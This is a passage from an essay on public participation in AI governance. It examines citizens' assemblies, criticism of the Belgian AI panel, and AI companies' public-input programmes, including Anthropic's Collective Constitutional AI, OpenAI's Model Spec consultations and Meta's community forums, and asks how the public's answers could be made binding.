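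A referendum would be harder to use for frontier AI. The United States has no national referendum, and Ireland requires one only to change its constitution. Same-sex marriage and abortion were also familiar issues that most voters could connect with people they knew. A safety threshold, such as a score on a cyberattack test, might need revising every year, and few people would vote on it that often. Voters could more plausibly decide a broad question, such as whether developers should need public permission to train the most capable models, and leave the thresholds to a regulator.

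### Who decides what the panel hears?

Organisers can influence a mini-public before anyone votes by choosing its question, experts and timetable. Petit and Oleart (2026) observed the Belgian panel and, in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, accused it of "citizenwashing", meaning it gave existing policy an appearance of public support without letting citizens challenge it.

Their case rests on several choices by the organisers. The panel began after EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act. Its main question was how AI should develop in Europe, which left little room to ask whether it should. A suggested reading list included books by the president of Microsoft and the head of Microsoft AI. More than 40 experts took part, but trade unions and critical digital-rights groups were absent. When a participant asked why a session on defence had not mentioned Israel's use of AI in Gaza, a moderator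 cut the question short. Before the final weekend, the organisers changed the mix of speakers because they thought members had become too negative about AI.

The last of these choices makes it hard to interpret the panel's change of opinion. Between the first and last sessions, members' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, their worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8, and their agreement that it threatened jobs fell from 2.9 to 1.5. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU presents these figures as evidence that citizens' panels transform their members. Learning about AI may have reassured people, but a more favourable set of speakers may also have done so, and the surveys cannot separate the two effects.

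The organisers have a partial defence. They let members choose the themes, and they skipped an opening lecture on AI to avoid imposing a framework. An oversight committee could also observe the sessions. The final report includes ideas that large technology companies would be unlikely to welcome, such as a possible tax on robots and a power to remove their systems from the market. *From Clicks to Consensus* adds that research has found mini-publics difficult for elites to manipulate through framing. But without an initial explanation of AI, members in Brussels had to form their first impressions from an afternoon of product demonstrations.

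Much of this can be fixed. An independent committee that includes critics as well as companies could choose the experts, and assembly members could call experts of their own. Members could also have the right to rewrite the question, so that a panel convened to discuss the safest way to train larger frontier models could answer that developers should stop.

### Advice that governments can ignore

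Mini-publics are almost always advisory. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate convention "without filter", but Germann and colleagues report that the government rejected 53 per cent of them and modified or watered down another 37 per cent, leaving about one in ten intact.

In the Irish experiment, ignoring a mini-public was no worse for perceived legitimacy than not holding one. Experiments by Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere found that it can be worse. Real participants may also react more strongly than people who read about an invented case. The Belgian members called their work a gift to the EU and made follow-up one of their main requests. Their average trust in European institutions was slightly lower at the end than at the beginning.

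Since 2019, the parliament of Belgium's small German-speaking community has had to debate the recommendations of its citizens' assemblies and explain why it rejects any of them. Making the recommendations binding would go further, but it would let a few dozen unelected people make law. The duty to respond places little burden on politicians and gives journalists a second occasion to report on the assembly. Applied to AI, it would have forced officials in Brussels to explain why deepfakes should stay in the lower-risk category.

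Several groups now want assemblies on larger questions about AI. An Irish parliamentary committee included a national citizens' assembly among the 85 recommendations of its first interim report, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*. The committee repeated the request in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In Scotland, a one-day meeting of 99 stakeholders led to a similar call, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. Citizens' Track on AI, an international campaign, wants to build citizen deliberation into global talks on AI.

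The political theorist Hélène Landemore has made the proposal closest to frontier governance. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) calls for a global citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to help set the speed of development. Independence would address much of Petit and Oleart's criticism, but it would make the advice easier to ignore, because no government would have asked for it. The assembly would also include few Americans, whose cooperation it would most need. If it had 100 members and mirrored the world's population, about four would be American. Congress would be free to disregard the assembly, and most American voters might never learn that it had met.

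## What have AI companies' public-input programmes changed?

An AI company could follow the public's advice much sooner than Congress could, because it writes the rules for its own models. Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each asked groups of people what those rules should be. The companies have named only a few resulting changes, all small. Nearly all the questions they asked were about how a model should behave, and hardly any were about whether or how fast to build the next one.

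### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic trained its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles its staff had compiled from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. During training, a model judged which of two answers better fitted a principle, and Anthropic then adjusted the model to give more answers like the preferred one. The principles were in plain English, so people outside the company could in theory write them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried this.

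They recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They turned away people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, because a trial run without this filter had produced poor data. The exercise therefore left out many of the people who follow AI least closely.

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) reports that participants were asked to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" They used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. After 30 votes, they could add their own. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements.

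Software then placed each participant on a two-dimensional map, with people who voted alike close together, and divided the map into two clusters of 708 and 386 people. For each statement, the researchers estimated the share of each cluster that agreed and multiplied the two shares to get a score between 0 and 1.

Suppose 99 per cent of the larger cluster and 65 per cent of the smaller one agree with a statement. About 87 per cent of all participants support it, but its score is only 0.99 × 0.65 = 0.64. If 86 per cent of each cluster agree with a second statement, its score is 0.74. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second statement would enter the constitution, even though slightly more people agreed with the first.

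*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) says the exercise points towards more democratic training, but describes it as a kind of majority rule. That description is only partly fair. Multiplying the shares protects the smaller cluster from the larger one, but does not protect a minority spread across both, such as a small religious group.

The researchers set the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half the concepts matched those in Anthropic's constitution. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on being accessible to people with disabilities.

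Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. For the last two tests below, people compared the models' answers, and the researchers converted the results into scores using the Elo rating system from chess.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (% correct) | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| School mathematics (% correct) | 85.6 | 85.2 |
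| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0 | 22 |

The Elo scores have margins of error of about 9 points. Only the difference in harmlessness was statistically significant, and barely so. It favoured Anthropic's constitution by 22 points, which means people would prefer the answer from the model trained on it only about 53 per cent of the time. The public model showed less social bias on all nine traits tested, including disability. It was also more likely to answer some questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

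These results show that the public's principles did little harm and possibly some good. They don't show whether the model followed those principles, which nobody measured directly. More than a year later, *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate how closely models trained this way follow individual principles.

The public model was an experiment, and Anthropic kept its own constitution for its products. It did adopt one idea from the research, reporting in its documentation for Claude 3, released in March 2024, that it had added a principle on respect for disability rights. In January 2026 it replaced the list of principles with a long document that explains the reasoning behind them (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*). Experts in fields such as law, philosophy and psychology helped with the new text, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution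 changes mean for the future of Claude*. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) now applies to the company's general-access models, and it is hard to trace anything in it to the thousand Americans consulted in 2023.

### OpenAI's grants and its rulebook

OpenAI began by funding outside experiments. *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced ten grants of $100,000 to test democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow. Nearly 1,000 teams or individuals applied, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). The winners each chose their own participants, questions and ways of combining answers. Rappler reports that one team, Collective Dialogues, found that people trusted a process more when it combined AI with other steps, such as expert editing or a final vote. In the same team's work, 85 per cent of participants supported a clause requiring regular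 updates to any policy.

The grants led OpenAI to create a team called Collective Alignment, but OpenAI did not attribute any rule to them. The team later consulted people about the Model Spec, in which OpenAI describes how its models should behave. Pilot studies with about 1,000 people influenced some of the changes announced in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025).

Another consultation followed that August. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 English readers in 19 countries, a third of whom lived in the United States. Without reading the Model Spec, each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 chatbot requests on sensitive subjects and explained each ranking.

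To compare these preferences with the Model Spec, OpenAI had one of its own models rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. The 80 per cent figure may overstate how well the Spec matches people's preferences, because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, and some of the agreement may have come from that training. The result also depends on the requests, which OpenAI chose.

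Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, which went to an internal review. Nobody asked the participants whether the amendments reflected what they had meant. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI agreed to clarify that its models may write political content for a broad audience. OpenAI refused to allow political content tailored to individuals, although many participants wanted it, and put off a decision on erotica for adults.

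OpenAI had a good reason for the refusal. Participants judged one answer at a time, and a single persuasive message to one voter looks harmless. The danger comes from a campaign sending millions of these messages, each tailored to its reader, and participants could not see that from the examples. But the same company ran the survey, interpreted the results and decided which of the public's wishes were too risky.

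In January 2026 OpenAI released more of what these participants had written. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) contains about 15,000 criteria for good answers to 986 requests, and a shorter version has up to four compatible criteria per request. One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted no religious commentary, while others wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context. The shorter version includes neither criterion, so a company that used it would not learn that people had disagreed. In a follow-up study, people preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Hitzig and colleagues offer the data for diagnosing how models behave, and OpenAI has not promised to follow the criteria.

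Of these programmes, the Model Spec consultations are the most likely to affect models in use today, because OpenAI still trains its models to follow the Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) credits public feedback with many changes since 2024, though this feedback includes complaints and online criticism as well as surveys. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes a commitment that humanity should control how AI behaviour is shaped, but in practice staff from across the company approve the final text.

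### Meta and the industry-wide forum

Meta used deliberative polls, as Taiwan's digital ministry did. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran three for it on generative AI, the last with several other companies:

| Date | Countries | People | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 | Principles for chatbots |
| October 2024 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 | How AI agents should interact with users |
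| November 2025 | India, United States | 503 | How people should use AI agents |

The first forum asked what principles should guide how chatbots deal with people, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2024]* (2024). The second asked how far AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user such as booking a flight, should personalise what they do and act unprompted, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025). Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* found that people in both forums were generally open to many uses of chatbots and agents, provided that companies kept them properly informed.

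Broxmeyer (2024) explains in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that Meta published the results so that other companies, researchers and governments could use them. It is much less clear how Meta itself used them. On its page about the forums, updated in March 2026, Meta names one product change, a tool called "mute assist" that detects speech in its virtual worlds. This change came from an earlier forum on bullying in the metaverse, not from any of the forums on generative AI.

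Outsiders would also have had trouble telling whether Meta had followed the forums' advice, because they had little to compare it with. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) found no detailed description from Meta, Google DeepMind or xAI of how their models should behave.

Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for the 2025 forum. Participants liked agents for repetitive, low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, but became more open to those uses if the user had to approve the final step. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that they also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. Ruth, the invented pharmacist, would probably have agreed with all of this. Most of the companies probably would too, since customers who trust agents are more likely to use them. In Stanford Deliberative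 Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, a Cohere executive welcomes the results because they underscore the importance of work the company was already doing.

The forum had some independence from the companies because academics and civil society groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing materials for balance. The Stanford lab planned another forum with more companies in 2026, but neither Meta nor the lab named any product that had changed because of the 2025 forum.

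### Who asked about the pace?

Asking the public how a chatbot should answer leaves out whether the company should build it. The method used in Anthropic's 2023 exercise made it almost impossible to raise other questions. If a participant had written, "Don't train a larger model until hospitals have checked this one," the researchers could not have reworded it to begin "Choose the response that", so they would probably have removed it as irrelevant. They did remove a suggestion that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no means of doing so.

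The other programmes limited their questions in advance. OpenAI's grants covered only model behaviour (SiliconANGLE, 2023), although the company acknowledged that other aspects of AI could benefit from democratic oversight. OpenAI's 2025 survey dealt with answers to sample requests, and the guiding questions for Meta's forums concerned how chatbots and agents should treat their users.

The partial exception is the Anthropic Public Record (Anthropic 2026), an online survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over that YouGov conducted in November and December 2025. Asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, respondents chose up to three answers from a list. Legal liability for AI companies came first, with 47 per cent, followed by putting safety before growth, with 44 per cent, and independent watchdogs with real power, with 29 per cent. Slowing AI development for safety was chosen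 by 27 per cent. This is compatible with polls in which majorities say that AI is moving too fast, since someone who wants a slowdown may think that liability would do more good.

The question was about the industry as a whole, not about whether Anthropic should delay its next model or what would have to happen before training could begin. Anthropic said that its existing policy proposals, including one that would let the government block dangerous releases, were relevant to the findings, but it named no decision that the survey had changed. When Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it was delaying a training run, it gave security and alignment as the reasons.

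### Participation without power

Before most of these programmes began, critics had described their risks. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, first circulated in 2020, the sociologist Mona Sloane and three co-authors warned of "participation-washing", in which an organisation invites people to take part and then uses their involvement to make its product look fair. They distinguished consultation from participation as justice, which requires lasting relationships and a real share of power. By that standard, the companies' programmes are all consultation, because most participants gave no more than a few hours and none had any say over what happened next.

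*Power to the People?* (2022), by the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane and colleagues, makes the related argument that a company can include people, for instance by collecting their data or opinions, without letting them influence the outcome. In one of the paper's examples of such influence, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and labelled about 300 hours of their language in 2018 for a speech-recognition project run by Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster. Because the community kept control of the recordings, it could refuse to give them to outside companies, whereas participants in the American and international programmes could not refuse anything that mattered to the company.

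Company employees reply that some public input is better than none. Kris Rose of Meta told Democracy Technologies that basing products on more democratic input "can only be a good thing". Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* goes further and argues that written principles let the public influence model training in a way that earlier methods did not. The disability principle in Claude 3 supports this case, because Anthropic might not have added it without the exercise, and a small improvement to a model with many users is worth having.

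Still, partial input could do harm if it made people think the larger questions were being dealt with. Huang and colleagues wrote that their own work did not cover public input into companies' governance and might distract from it. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* makes a similar argument about Anthropic's 2026 constitution. The more thoroughly a company's document deals with a question, such as the use of AI to choose bombing targets, the more settled the question appears, even though only legislatures and treaties can properly settle it. Nobody has measured whether these programmes make people less interested in regulation. Any such effect is probably small, since few people have heard of the programmes. The programmes have not won the companies much trust either. Anthropic's survey found that only 15 per cent of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed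 and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed.

### What would make the answers binding?

From 2009, Facebook, now part of Meta, agreed to be bound by user votes on its policies if at least 30 per cent of active users took part. In December 2012 it proposed several changes, including abolishing the votes. About 669,000 people voted and 88 per cent objected, but Facebook had roughly a billion users, so a binding result required some 300 million votes. Facebook went ahead with the changes.

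A random sample avoids the turnout problem because a thousand people can make a decision without hundreds of millions having to take an interest. Before seeing the answers, the company would have to commit to letting them settle a specific decision and state what result would settle it. OpenAI could have promised, for example, to adopt any amendment that two-thirds of participants supported after reading its exact wording and the arguments against it. It could have kept the right to overrule them on safety grounds if an independent panel agreed. The ban on tailored political messages might well have survived such a review, and the public would have had better grounds for accepting it.

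Somebody outside the company must also be able to enforce the promise. Meta has accepted something like this for individual posts. Since 2020 its Oversight Board, which it funds through a separate trust, has ruled on whether specific posts should stay up, and Meta has promised to comply unless doing so would break the law. The board's wider policy recommendations are only advisory. An AI company could give a citizens' panel similar powers in its corporate charter or in a contract. It would also have to publish its rules and let outsiders test whether its models follow them, since a binding rule is of little use if nobody can check compliance. OpenAI has made a start by releasing tests of how well its models follow its Model Spec.

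Making the public's answers binding would invite Lafont's objection to mini-publics, that a few people chosen by lot would be deciding for everyone else. This objection has less force when the alternative is a decision by a company's staff, whom nobody outside the company chose either, but more when the decision is as consequential as whether to train a much more powerful model.

A single company's promise would also achieve less on the pace of AI development than on how models behave. If a panel told Anthropic to make Claude more accessible to blind people, blind users would benefit whatever OpenAI did. If it told Anthropic to wait a year before training its next model, OpenAI, Google and Meta could carry on, so Anthropic's managers would have a strong commercial reason not to ask the panel about pace at all. A binding public decision about pace would therefore probably have to be a law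 that applied to all of these companies.
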